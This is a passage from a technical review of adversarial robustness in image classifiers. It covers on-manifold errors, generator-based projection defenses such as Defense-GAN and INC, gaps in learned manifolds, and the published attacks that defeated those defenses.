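Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images to see how on-manifold robustness relates to accuracy. With more training images, both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like real errors. The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly depended on test error, except for networks with adversarial training.

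Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) give a theoretical result that fits this pattern in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. They studied two-layer networks and low-dimensional data in a higher-dimensional input space. They proved that the gap between the two dimensions doesn't affect accuracy on the data but makes a network trained on clean data more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the manifold. Improving accuracy on the manifold therefore doesn't necessarily make a network more robust to these perturbations.

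Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on the images their latent-code attack produced. This on-manifold adversarial training reduced test error considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images, and most of the gain remained when a VAE-GAN replaced the true generator. On the real datasets, the benefit depended on how well the generator had learned the data. It remained significant on EMNIST but largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. For EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain without a generator by training on images that were rotated, shifted or similarly changed to mislead the classifier.

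The method also needs reliable labels. With one generator for all classes, the attack turned some images into other characters, and training on them with their original labels slightly increased test error.

On-manifold training had no effect on robustness to ordinary attacks. It complements projection, which removes the perturbations those attacks add but leaves in place the errors that on-manifold training reduces. Jalal and colleagues' Robust Manifold Defense also uses adversarial training with a generator.

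### Curves that may cross themselves

The spheres never touch, and Stutz and colleagues also treated their classes as separate. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) chose a task in which the classes meet, so that they could measure each image's true difficulty. The classifier has to determine whether a curve in a 60 by 60 pixel image crosses itself. In their main dataset, SineNet, each curve is a sum of 300 sine waves, with a latent code of 1,200 random numbers. A program determines the true label from the curve's geometry, so they could recompute the label after an attack instead of assuming it was unchanged.

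A ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, had 98.75% accuracy on new images after training on 66 million images, each used only once. Accuracy was 97.95% with about 2 million training images and 89.35% with about 33,000.

An attack on the pixels with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, a loss of about 86 points. An attack on the latent code, at the most effective of nine budgets, reduced it only to 94.8%, a loss of about 4 points. Kindermans and Staats describe this difference as a reduction of over 90% in the attack's effectiveness.

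The comparison is approximate because a distance of 0.15 in pixels has no fixed equivalent in latent codes. But a larger latent budget didn't help the attacker. Larger moves more often changed the true label and tended to produce curves that were easier to classify. A better attack would check the true label at each step, stop at the first real error, and choose the best budget for each image. It would find at least as many errors, so 94.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy along the manifold.

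The remaining errors were mostly on difficult images. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each latent code was from one with the other true label. About 6% of ordinary images were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the images the network misclassified without an attack. The errors found by the on-manifold attack were closer to the true boundary than ordinary images but farther from it than the errors made without an attack. Many look ambiguous, with a crossing that is hard to spot, and Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. Some of these would not count as adversarial examples, which must have a clear true label. A few errors well away from the boundary are harder to excuse. The pixel attack succeeded on both easy and hard images.

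As a check, another network was trained on images with random noise added to the pixels. The noise was much larger than the attacker's budget, so it effectively widened the manifold to include the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This suggests that the standard network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like the attacked ones.

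At 120 by 120 pixels, accuracy was 99.59% without an attack and 98.62% under the strongest on-manifold attack. The latter was higher than with fewer pixels, but the standard network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training restored only part of the robustness, with 88.52% accuracy under an attack with the same change per pixel as before. Adding pixels thus reduced errors on the manifold but increased vulnerability off it, as the theory of Haldar and colleagues would suggest.

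### Why the three studies differ

| | Spheres | FONTS | SineNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | 500 | 784 | 3,600 |
| Dimensions of the manifold | 499 | 6 for each letter and typeface | At most 1,200, probably far fewer |
| Training examples | 50 million | 250 to 40,000 | 66 million |
| Gap between classes | 0.3 | Treated as separate | None |
| Errors on the manifold | Extremely rare, but near typical points | Rarer as test error falls | Rare, mostly on difficult images |

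Dimension is a better explanation for the contrast between the spheres and SineNet than the amount of data, because the two networks were trained on similar numbers of examples. SineNet's curves vary less than 1,200 latent numbers would imply. The waves have low frequencies and their sums are smooth, so many different settings of those numbers produce nearly the same curve. Kindermans and Staats also made a simpler dataset in which only 14 numbers determine each curve, and networks trained on either dataset were more than 97% accurate on the other.

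Natural images also seem to have few dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 for a class of photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled collection, although each image has 150,528 pixel values. At an error rate of 1%, the theorem would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.5 on a sphere in 20 dimensions, compared with 0.10 in 500. If photographs behave at all like this, errors on their manifold can be much farther from typical images than errors on the 500-dimensional spheres are from typical points.

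High dimension does more harm off the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues also measured the set of all inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, and found that it had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions. A set with that many dimensions passes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when this set had fewer dimensions. An exact projector would keep most of the set from reaching the classifier. Projection is therefore more useful for low-dimensional data, because there are fewer nearby errors on the manifold and more errors off the manifold for projection to remove.

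The gap between classes affects which errors remain. No data lie between the two spheres, so every error on them is a clear mistake. In SineNet, a small change can remove a crossing, and even a very accurate classifier will be unsure near that point. The studies also measured different things. Gilmer and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error without setting a budget, and their figure of 0.18 is nearly a fifth of the inner sphere's radius. Kindermans and Staats note that these points aren't images or sounds, so changes to them can't be called imperceptible.

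### Are they only test errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold robustness "is nothing different than generalization", meaning performance on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that could occur in the real data, so a large enough test set would contain it or something very similar. On this view, the remedy is better generalization. The theorem for the spheres also suggests this, since no classifier there can keep its errors far from typical points unless those errors are extremely rare.

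No practical test set is large enough to rule out errors this rare. At the estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, testing the ellipsoid network on a billion random points per second would take about 3,000 years, on average, to find a single mistake. An attack that follows the gradient needs at most 1,000 steps to find one.

Some of these errors can be found without a search. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) describes moving each training point straight across to the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label. Because both spheres are symmetric, the moved points have the same distribution as fresh data, yet a network trained by gradient descent on the original points gets all of the moved ones wrong. Its errors are concentrated in places that depend on its training data, where independent random samples almost never land.

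Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give an exact account of a simple case. The true label depends on which side of a flat boundary a point lies, and the classifier has learned a slightly tilted version of that boundary. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the point's position relative to the true boundary unchanged, so that the true label can't change. Only the tilt of the learned boundary makes such an attack possible. Suppose the data are Gaussian in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point has length 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The probability that a consistent attack can change the classifier's answer is then

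2Φ(ε√d · s) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and s is the sine of the angle between the two boundaries.

If the cosine of that angle is 0.99, then s is 0.14, and with noise-free labels the classifier gets 4.5% of random points wrong in any number of dimensions. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can change its answer on about 25% of points when d = 500 and on about 84% when d = 10,000. Gaussian data fill the whole space, so all of these attacks stay on the manifold. The attacks disappear only if s = 0, when the classifier makes no errors. Stutz and colleagues are therefore right that imperfect learning is the cause in this model, where it accounts for all of the vulnerability, but the test error doesn't determine how large the vulnerability is.

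Trained networks with similar test error can also differ greatly in on-manifold robustness, at least when the manifold is learned. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared two MNIST classifiers, one with ordinary adversarial training (98.7% accuracy on clean digits) and one trained on images from a generator (98.6%). Under an attack on the generator's latent codes, the first classified 15.5% of digits correctly and the second 96.8%. Under an ordinary pixel attack, the first classified 95.5% correctly and the second 2.1%. Some attacked images may not be realistic digits, so these figures are less certain than results on FONTS or the spheres.

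Xiao and colleagues also claim that on-manifold attacks are stronger than off-manifold attacks on photographs, which conflicts with the findings of Stutz and colleagues. Their best evidence is a test on CIFAR-10 with the same ℓ2 budget for both kinds of attack. Perturbations limited to the 500 directions in which training images vary most reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 12%, while perturbations limited to the 500 directions in which they vary least reduced it to 22%. But a flat space of 500 dimensions is a poor substitute for a curved manifold with perhaps 20, and most perturbations within it would leave the manifold. The test therefore shows that some directions are more damaging than others, but it doesn't show that the damaging images are realistic.

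Projection leaves these errors in place whatever they are called, so their effect on a projection-based defense depends on how many an attacker can reach. SineNet suggests that with few dimensions and almost unlimited, correctly labeled data, there may be very few, and exact projection would then stop most pixel attacks. Kindermans and Staats accordingly consider the idea behind projection-based defenses sound and blame the failure of earlier ones on the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold. However, they did not test a projector, and the classifiers those earlier defenses protected had far less training data.

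## Where the learned manifold differs from the data

A classifier that makes no errors on real data can still fail on unrealistic outputs of the generator, and exact projection does not change those outputs. Jang and colleagues explain why a generator may be unable to avoid producing them.

### A bridge between two moons

The two moons dataset consists of two half-circles in the plane, one for each class, that interlock without touching. Suppose a generator G draws its latent codes from a single Gaussian and is continuous, so that nearby codes give nearby outputs. To imitate the data, G must map some codes to the upper moon and others to the lower one. Along a straight line between two such codes, one for each moon, the outputs form an unbroken path from one moon to the other. That path must cross the empty space between them, so G produces a bridge of points that belong to neither class.

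A classifier that is right on both moons assigns different labels to the two ends of the bridge, so the label must change somewhere between them. Without data on the bridge, training doesn't determine where. Suppose the bridge is 1 unit long and the label changes 0.1 from the upper moon. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.15 starts where the bridge meets the upper moon and moves the input 0.12 along the bridge. The new point is still far closer to the upper moon, but the classifier assigns it to the lower one. Projection onto the real data would undo the move, but exact projection onto the learned manifold leaves the point in place because the bridge is part of that manifold.

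If the classifier's answer changed halfway along the bridge instead, the same attack would need a budget of more than 0.5. The generator creates the bridge, but the point where the classifier's answer changes determines how close to the data an attacker can find an error on it.

### The topology theorem

The formal argument uses probability density because real data are noisy and a Gaussian has nonzero density everywhere. For a threshold λ, the density superlevel set contains every point where the density is at least λ. Like the land above a given height on a map, this set may be one piece or several separate pieces, called connected components.

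Jang and colleagues model each observation as a point on the data manifold plus random noise. Their Theorem 1 concerns the data alone. If the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, there is a threshold λ* at which the superlevel set contains the whole data manifold and no island contains two classes. Theorem 2 adds a generator and makes three further assumptions:

- The latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussian clusters.
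- The data manifold has n_X separate pieces, one for each class.
- The generator is continuous.

The theorem states that if n_Z is less than n_X, the superlevel sets of the data and of the generator have different numbers of islands at λ*. By Corollary 1, there is then a point where the generator's density is at least λ* and the data's density is below λ*, and INC can return such a point as its projection. The theorem makes no assumption about training, so longer training or more data would not remove the mismatch.

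However, the proof wrongly treats the generator's superlevel set as the image of the latent superlevel set, which ignores how G changes densities. Density falls where G stretches a small range of codes over a large region. Suppose the codes come from a standard Gaussian on a line, and G stretches the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 over an empty gap of length 1. The density in the gap is then about 0.40/50 = 0.008. At a threshold of 0.01, the generator's superlevel set has two disconnected parts, although G is continuous and the codes come from one cluster. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how much G can stretch the latent space.

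A weaker claim holds without that limit. Any Gaussian mixture gives every code positive density, so the set of all outputs of a continuous generator is connected, however many clusters the mixture has. A defense that searches over all codes without penalizing improbable ones can therefore end on a bridge, even though low density makes bridges rare among random samples.

### The toy experiments

Jang and colleagues tested their argument on three two-dimensional datasets: two moons, three interleaved spirals and two concentric circles. They drew 1,000 points from each class's curve and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their generator was Real NVP, a reversible network that pairs each point in the plane with exactly one latent code. The class-ignorant version had one fewer Gaussian cluster than the data had classes, while the class-aware version learned each class from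 its own cluster. At a density threshold of 0.01, the class-ignorant generators joined classes, and the class-aware ones generally kept them apart.

With a reversible generator, every input has a code that reproduces it exactly, so INC's usual search for the closest output would return all inputs unchanged, including adversarial ones. Jang and colleagues therefore modified INC to penalize improbable codes, which keeps the search near the region where the generator puts most of its probability.

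To test the projection, they took 100 points on each curve and moved each one by 0.2 at right angles to the curve, once in each direction. Exact projection onto the true curve should undo this move. They measured the projection error, the distance between INC's output and the original point. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Dataset | Class-ignorant generator | Class-aware generator |
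|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 (0.666) | 0.148 (0.208) |
| Spirals | 1.523 (1.338) | 0.443 (0.440) |
| Circles | 0.699 (0.491) | 0.180 (0.259) |

Class-aware generators reduced the mean error by more than two thirds on every dataset. If the learned manifold contains the original point, the 2ε guarantee limits an exact projector's error to 0.4. The mean error exceeds that limit on all three datasets for class-ignorant generators, and on the spirals for class-aware ones.

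Jang and colleagues illustrate two causes of failure on the two moons. In the first, the search starts on the wrong moon and stops at the point of that moon closest to the input. The output is realistic but belongs to the wrong class, so even a perfect classifier gives the input the wrong label. The search causes this failure, and Defense-GAN has the same weakness. In the second, the search moves onto the bridge and ends at a point that isn't realistic data. Only this second failure comes from a distribution gap, and trying more starting codes would not remove the bridge.

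The table can't separate the two causes, because the class-aware method changed both the search and the generator. It ran one search from each class's cluster, kept each search within its cluster and chose the closest result. The class-ignorant search started from fewer codes.

In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of starts. They deliberately overfitted a simple classifier so that its decision boundary ran close to the training data, then mapped its predictions over a 300 by 300 grid of points. With the class-aware projection, the map looked more like the one produced by projecting onto the true curves. This suggests that the bridges themselves cause some harm, although the evidence is only pictures, without error rates.

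Having enough clusters doesn't guarantee separation either. Jang and colleagues trained another class-aware generator on the two moons, with its two latent clusters side by side instead of one above the other, and a bridge still appeared. They explain this by viewing a reversible generator as moving the latent clusters continuously toward the data. Clusters that start side by side have to move around each other to reach the interlocking moons.

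Experiments in the plane can't establish how much bridges matter for images. A curve in the plane has only one perpendicular direction, while a photograph has thousands of directions that lead off the manifold. Real NVP's codes also have as many dimensions as its outputs, so its learned manifold is a region of high density in the plane, unlike the thin surface that a GAN produces from a short code. No one knows how many separate pieces a class of photographs has, and one cluster per class may be too few. Jang and colleagues moved their points in a fixed direction and measured distances, but did not search for inputs that fool a classifier, so the table does not show how often an attacker would find a bridge within the budget.

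### Wrong noise levels and latent dimensions

The learned manifold can also be wrong because the generator fits noise as if it were data. *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) studies this problem in the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE trains a decoder, which turns a latent code into an output, together with an encoder, which estimates the codes that could have produced a given input. The model treats each observation as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise. The decoder's outputs form the learned manifold, and a defense is meant to remove the rest of the input as noise.

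In the most common version of a VAE, the encoder describes the possible codes for an input by a Gaussian with independent coordinates. The true distribution of codes may not fit that description, for example when two widely separated codes produce nearly the same output. VAE training rewards both a close match to the data and a good fit between the true distribution and this Gaussian. When the two goals conflict, training can favor a decoder that matches the data less well.

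Yacoby and colleagues demonstrated this on small synthetic datasets with known generating functions. They trained each model ten times, starting five runs from the true parameters, and kept the run with the best value of the training objective. On some datasets, the selected model was wrong even though its network could represent the true one. When the data formed three clusters around a circle, for example, the VAE spread probability over the gaps between clusters. The wrong models scored better than the true one, so the objective caused the errors, and longer training would not have helped.

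Estimates of the noise level and the latent dimension can go wrong in the same way. For points along a spiral, the true noise variance was 0.01. Optimizing the objective gave 0.014 when Yacoby and colleagues recalculated the noise after training, and 0.020 when they trained it jointly with the networks. In two other datasets, a single latent number determined each noise-free point, but the objective was better with two or three latent dimensions and a smaller noise estimate. The improvement was clear for a figure-eight curve and slight for the clusters.

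Extra latent dimensions can weaken a projection defense because they let the decoder reproduce noise. Yacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that is correct everywhere on a curve but wrong in places around it. An attacker moves a point off the curve and across the classifier's boundary. Projecting the point onto the true curve returns it to the correct side. But a VAE with too many latent dimensions and too low a noise estimate learns a manifold that fills almost the whole plane. Projecting onto that manifold barely moves the point, so the classifier still gets it wrong.

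The illustration follows a single attacked point and gives no success rates, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how common it is. The mechanism fits Samangouei and colleagues' explanation of why longer searches made Defense-GAN less accurate on attacked digits.

Yacoby and colleagues also dispute the claim that a single Gaussian cluster of codes causes poor generators. The true generating function for their three clusters is itself continuous and takes one Gaussian number as input. It changes very steeply between the clusters, so few points fall in the gaps. The proof of Theorem 2 does not account for this case. They instead blame the encoder's simple description. A VAE variant with a richer description came closer to the true distribution but did not fully match it.

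Both accounts support drawing latent codes from several clusters. By Jang and colleagues' reasoning, this helps because the generator no longer has to join the classes. Yacoby and colleagues recommend it for clustered data because the decoder no longer has to change so steeply.

### Missing modes

A generator can also fail to produce some real data. This is called mode collapse when the generator misses whole modes, which are regions where the data are concentrated, such as one style of handwriting. Suppose a generator trained on digits never produces a 7 with a bar through its stem. Projection then moves every barred 7 to the closest image the generator can make. The classifier may still be right if that image is a plain 7, but if it is another digit, the defense mislabels a clean input.

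With exact projection, clean accuracy can fall by at most the share of real data that the learned manifold omits, because projection leaves every other clean input unchanged. In INC, the error can be a rejection instead of a misclassification. If a barred 7 is farther from the learned manifold than the distance threshold allows, the defense rejects it as unnatural even though it is a genuine digit.

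In the circles experiment, the learned manifold differs mildly from the data. At the density threshold of 0.01, the class-aware generator correctly produced two separate pieces, but neither was a closed ring. Jang and colleagues explain that high-density regions of a Gaussian mixture have no holes, and that a reversible continuous generator can't add any. The outer ring must therefore have a break, since a filled disk would include the inner circle. Projection would move a clean point in the break to one of the broken ends, which belongs to the same class, so a small break may not reduce accuracy. The experiments did not measure the break's effect on accuracy.

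Missing modes are easier to detect than bridges because they reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, which a defender can measure without running an attack. A bridge has no effect on clean inputs that are already on the learned manifold, so a defense can score perfectly on clean data even though an attacker can still use the bridge.

The two kinds of gap are related. As Yacoby and colleagues point out, a model that gives too little probability to one region must give too much to another, because total probability is fixed. The excess may fall on other real data, where it does little harm, or in the spaces between modes.

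### Joined modes in diffusion and flow models

Recent work on diffusion models suggests that better generators have not eliminated these gaps. In this work, a hallucination is a generated sample in a region where the real data have zero or negligible density. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a human hand with extra fingers. Much of the research concerns mode interpolation, in which a sample falls between two modes of the data. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) calls it common in diffusion models and applies the same definition to video generators.

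Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, relate these samples to the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the density, which a diffusion model learns in order to remove noise. They trained models on numbers from three narrow, well-separated Gaussian peaks and counted samples that fell outside the peaks. Stronger regularization, which makes the learned score smoother, produced more such samples, and so did a smaller training set. Some remained even without regularization. They also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a distance δ from a region where the data are dense:

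p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2).

Here C is the lowest model density at the edge of that region, S is the largest size of the learned score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes with position. Over a distance δ, the logarithm of the density can't fall by more than Sδ + Lδ²/2, which gives the bound. The density is therefore never zero, and a smoother score (smaller L) guarantees more density between the modes. But the guaranteed amount can be negligible. With S = 10 and L = 100, the bound at δ = 1 is C · e⁻⁶⁰. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem is that real models put noticeable probability in the gaps.

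Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, found that the sampling method also affects how often a diffusion model hallucinates. DDPM adds fresh random noise at each denoising step, whereas DDIM is deterministic. They generated 100,000 samples with each method from the same model, trained on data with 25 Gaussian peaks arranged in a grid. They counted a sample as an interpolation if it was more than five standard deviations from every peak but within five of a line joining two peaks. DDIM produced many more interpolations than DDPM, and taking more, smaller steps did not eliminate the difference.

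Their explanation divides the end of sampling into two phases. A sample first moves rapidly toward the line between two nearby peaks, then along that line toward one of them. Near the midpoint, the pulls of the two peaks almost cancel, so a deterministic sample may run out of steps before it moves away. DDPM's random noise tends to push samples off the midpoint, and adding a few noisy steps at the end of DDIM sampling also reduced the number of interpolations.

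The theory assumes an exact score, so a sample can get stuck even without learning errors. But the theory does not explain how often this happens. Ashiq and colleagues note that under mild conditions the two methods give the same distribution in the ideal case, so the difference in frequency must come from departures from that ideal. Most of their experiments used Gaussian peaks in a few dimensions, although they report a similar difference for counting errors in images.

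*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) repeats the topological argument for flow models, which carry random noise to data along smooth paths. A smooth, invertible map can't split one Gaussian into separate pieces, so thin bridges of probability connect the modes. A generator can reduce the density of a bridge, as in the example that exposed the gap in Theorem 2's proof, but this requires a very steep map, which makes sampling slow and unstable.

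Attempts to remove these samples have had limited success. Bhosale and colleagues reduced hallucinations by up to about a quarter by making the learned score less smooth. They report that a competing method, which steers each sample toward a class during denoising, leads to mode collapse. If so, that method removes points between the modes but loses some of the modes themselves, and a defense that used it might resist attacks better but lose clean accuracy. Interpolation is also not always an error. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers deliberately guided a diffusion model to interpolate between attributes, producing results that its training data did not contain.

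These studies bear on defenses mostly indirectly, because they examine generation and do not put a defense in front of a classifier. They support the claim that current generators still put probability where real data have almost none. But they measure how often random samples fall there, whereas an attacker searches for such points. A generator that produces a quarter fewer stray samples may still have the same bridges for an attacker to find. Conversely, a common kind of stray sample is harmless if it lies outside every attacker's budget. A classifier may also correctly label a six-fingered hand as a hand, and some stray images have no clear label at all. The rates may also differ for diffusion purifiers, which start from an attacked image with noise added, while the samples in these studies started from pure noise.

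## Attacks that search the generator's latent space

An attacker can adjust a generator's latent code step by step until the classifier mislabels the resulting image, rather than relying on random sampling to produce a mislabeled one. Between 2017 and 2019, two groups used this kind of search against projection-based defenses, mainly Defense-GAN.

Earlier purifiers were easier to attack. MagNet (2017) passes each input once through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An attacker can easily compute gradients through such a network, and Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet in the same year. Samangouei and colleagues expected Defense-GAN to be more robust, especially against white-box attackers, because it finds the latent code by gradient descent rather than in a single pass.

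### Breaking a perfect projector

Athalye and colleagues first attacked an idealized Defense-GAN with exact projection, which leaves generated images unchanged. The attacker then only needs a latent code z whose image is close to the original digit x and fools the classifier. They looked for one by minimizing

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is a loss that is small when the classifier mislabels the image, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The search started from the code whose image was closest to x and took 50,000 gradient steps, which needed less than a minute per digit. The gradient passes through the generator only once per step, so it neither vanishes nor explodes.

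The attack succeeded every time against an MNIST classifier with 99.3% accuracy. The mean distance from the original digit was 0.0027 in the paper's per-pixel units, compared with 0.0019 for an attack on the same classifier without a defense. Exact projection would therefore have forced the attacker to make changes at most about 1.46 times as large. The factor could be smaller, because the attacker may also submit an image off the manifold that projects onto the same G(z), and the 2ε guarantee implies that this image may be only half as far from x.

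Results on photographs may differ from results on digits. When Fawzi and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, changes that stayed on the learned manifold had to be about 30 times as large as changes that left it. The small gain on MNIST is therefore not an estimate of what exact projection could do on other datasets. Athalye and colleagues chose MNIST because Samangouei and colleagues had not claimed that Defense-GAN was secure on CIFAR-10.

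Athalye and colleagues did not test whether the images they found are realistic digits, so some of the errors may come from a distribution gap.

### Why the real defense resisted longer

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search often moved them to other images that the classifier labeled correctly. This happened even though Athalye and colleagues ran a much longer search than the defense's designers did. According to Jalal and colleagues, Athalye's group used 20,000 gradient steps and 20 starting codes, while the designers used 200 steps and 10 codes.

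Athalye and colleagues therefore designed another attack, using a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It relies on the fact that a purifier usually returns an image close to its input. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Run the real purifier g on the current image x′ to get g(x′).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x′).
3. Change x′ in the direction of that gradient, as if the purifier had returned x′ unchanged.

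The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it is useful enough over many steps. With a penalty on the ℓ2 distance, BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%.

An imperfect projector thus resisted the attack better than a perfect one would have. In their summary of results, Athalye and colleagues list 55% accuracy for Defense-GAN but add that the principle behind it has 0%. The imperfect projector probably did better because the attack on the ideal defense looks for the smallest change that works, so its images tend to be only just past the classifier's decision boundary. A small projection error can easily move such an image back to the correct side.

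The search's errors are not a sound basis for security, because nothing steers them toward the correct label and an attacker can compensate by moving further past the boundary. They also weaken the 2ε guarantee. The 55% figure came from one attack with approximate gradients, so it was only an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy. In a talk at a 2018 machine-learning conference, Carlini presented completely breaking Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

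### Searching over pairs of latent codes

Jalal and colleagues took up that challenge in the 2019 revision of their paper, where they attack invert-and-classify (INC). INC rejects any input at least η away from its projection. The attack starts from a bound on how far apart two projections can be.

Let x be a real image that INC accepts and x′ an altered version, at most ε away, that it also accepts. INC projects x to G(z) and x′ to G(z′). Then:

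1. G(z) is less than η from x, because INC accepted x.
2. x′ is at most ε from x, by the attacker's budget.
3. G(z′) is less than η from x′, because INC accepted x′.

By the triangle inequality, G(z) and G(z′) are less than η + ε + η = 2η + ε apart. An attack can therefore change INC's answer only if the classifier gives different labels to two generated images this close together.

Jalal and colleagues search for such pairs directly. They adjust both codes, z and z′, to make the classifier's outputs on the two images as different as possible while keeping the images within 2η + ε of each other. They call this the "overpowered attack" because the attacker doesn't have to start from a real image and can, in effect, choose where INC's search ends for both inputs.

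If no pair with different labels exists, no attack within the budget can change INC's classification of any image it accepts. This holds even if INC's search for the nearest point is poor, because the proof uses only the distance threshold. The existence of such a pair does not imply that an attack on a real image would succeed, since both images in the pair may be far from any real image. It is also hard to show that no such pair exists, because a gradient search can miss one.

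Jalal and colleagues ran the attack on CelebA, against a classifier that labeled faces as male or female. The attack limited the mean squared difference between the two images in a pair to about 0.0002 per color value, though pairs counted as valid up to 0.0005. After 10,000 iterations, 93% of the pairs were valid, and the classifier labeled the two images differently in 57% of the valid pairs. Many images combined features of both classes, and the differences within a pair included slight changes to facial hair or the eyes. The two images in some pairs may therefore lie on opposite sides of a real class boundary, in which case the change of label isn't clearly an error.

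It is unclear whether these pairs also fooled the full defense. Jalal and colleagues write that none did, and attribute this to INC's imperfect projection, but their results table lists 0% accuracy for INC under the same attack. The table also shows that projection lowered accuracy on unaltered faces, from 97% for the classifier alone to 84% with INC.

### Making the attack survive the search

Against Defense-GAN, the attacker has to start from a given test digit, so Jalal and colleagues searched for one code instead of two. They also had to deal with the projection errors that had defeated the earlier attack. Their method was to simulate those errors with random noise:

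1. Find the latent code whose image is closest to the test digit x.
2. Add a random vector of length σ to the generated image, and measure how strongly the classifier prefers a wrong label. Average the result over 100 random vectors.
3. Adjust the code to increase this average, with a penalty that keeps the generated image within the allowed distance of x.
4. After many steps and several restarts, submit the best generated image, without the noise.

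Because of the noise, the attacker can't rely on a small region of misclassified images. The classifier has to be wrong on most images at a distance σ from G(z), so it can still be wrong when Defense-GAN's search ends at a somewhat different image.

The attack, with σ = 0.5 and the same long search as Athalye and colleagues, reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The original settings of Samangouei and colleagues used a shorter search, which gave more variable results. With those settings, Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ from 1 to 3.5 for each digit, and accuracy fell to 5%. The extra variation in the projector forced the attacker to use more noise but gave the defense almost no lasting protection. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

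### How large the changes were

The strength of these results depends on the size of the perturbations, which both papers report "per pixel". Athalye and colleagues give one distance as both 0.0019 per pixel and 1.45 without normalization. Dividing 1.45 by the 784 pixels of a digit image gives 0.00185, so the per-pixel figure is the ordinary ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixels. Other common conventions don't match, since the root-mean-square change would be 0.052 and the mean squared change would be 0.0027. Jalal and colleagues also divide the ℓ2 distance by 784 in their formula for the attack.

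| Attack on MNIST | Distance per pixel | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without a defense | 0.0019 (mean) | 1.45 |
| Ideal Defense-GAN | 0.0027 (mean) | 2.1 |
| Real Defense-GAN, BPDA | 0.0051 (maximum) | 4.0 |
| Real Defense-GAN, latent search with noise | 0.0051 (maximum) | 4.0 |

Athalye and colleagues describe 0.0051 as the maximum for their successful attacks, while Jalal and colleagues describe it as the average for those attacks. The noise-based attack, which reached 3%, had the same limit as BPDA if 0.0051 was a maximum and a stricter limit if it was an average.

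An ℓ2 distance of 4.0 is large for a digit. It can turn 16 pixels from black to white, or change every pixel by 0.14. It is also more than two and a half times the budget of 1.5 for which Jalal and colleagues trained their own robust classifier. A change this large may turn one digit into another, in which case the defense should output a different label.

One way to judge an attack budget ε is by how well any classifier could do under it. If two digits of different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, and no classifier can label both correctly. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) uses such conflicts among the MNIST training digits to calculate bounds on the best possible error rate. The lower bound is zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.52 and 2.0, and the upper bound rises sharply from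 3.0 upward. Part of the rise occurs because the calculation is loose, but it can only occur if there are many conflicting pairs.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found a similar limit in practice. They trained networks to distinguish 3s from 7s under attack, and training failed to converge when the attack budget exceeded 3.8. They believe the attacker can then move a large fraction of the digits close to the boundary between the classes. Neither study asked people what the altered digits looked like.

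Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used human judges to test whether small changes could turn a digit into a different digit. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. An automated attack that changed as few pixels as possible succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. One of their examples turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, which is an ℓ2 distance of at most √20, or about 4.5. They did not test ℓ2 budgets, but the example suggests that a budget of 4.0 nearly allows a real change of label for at least some digits.

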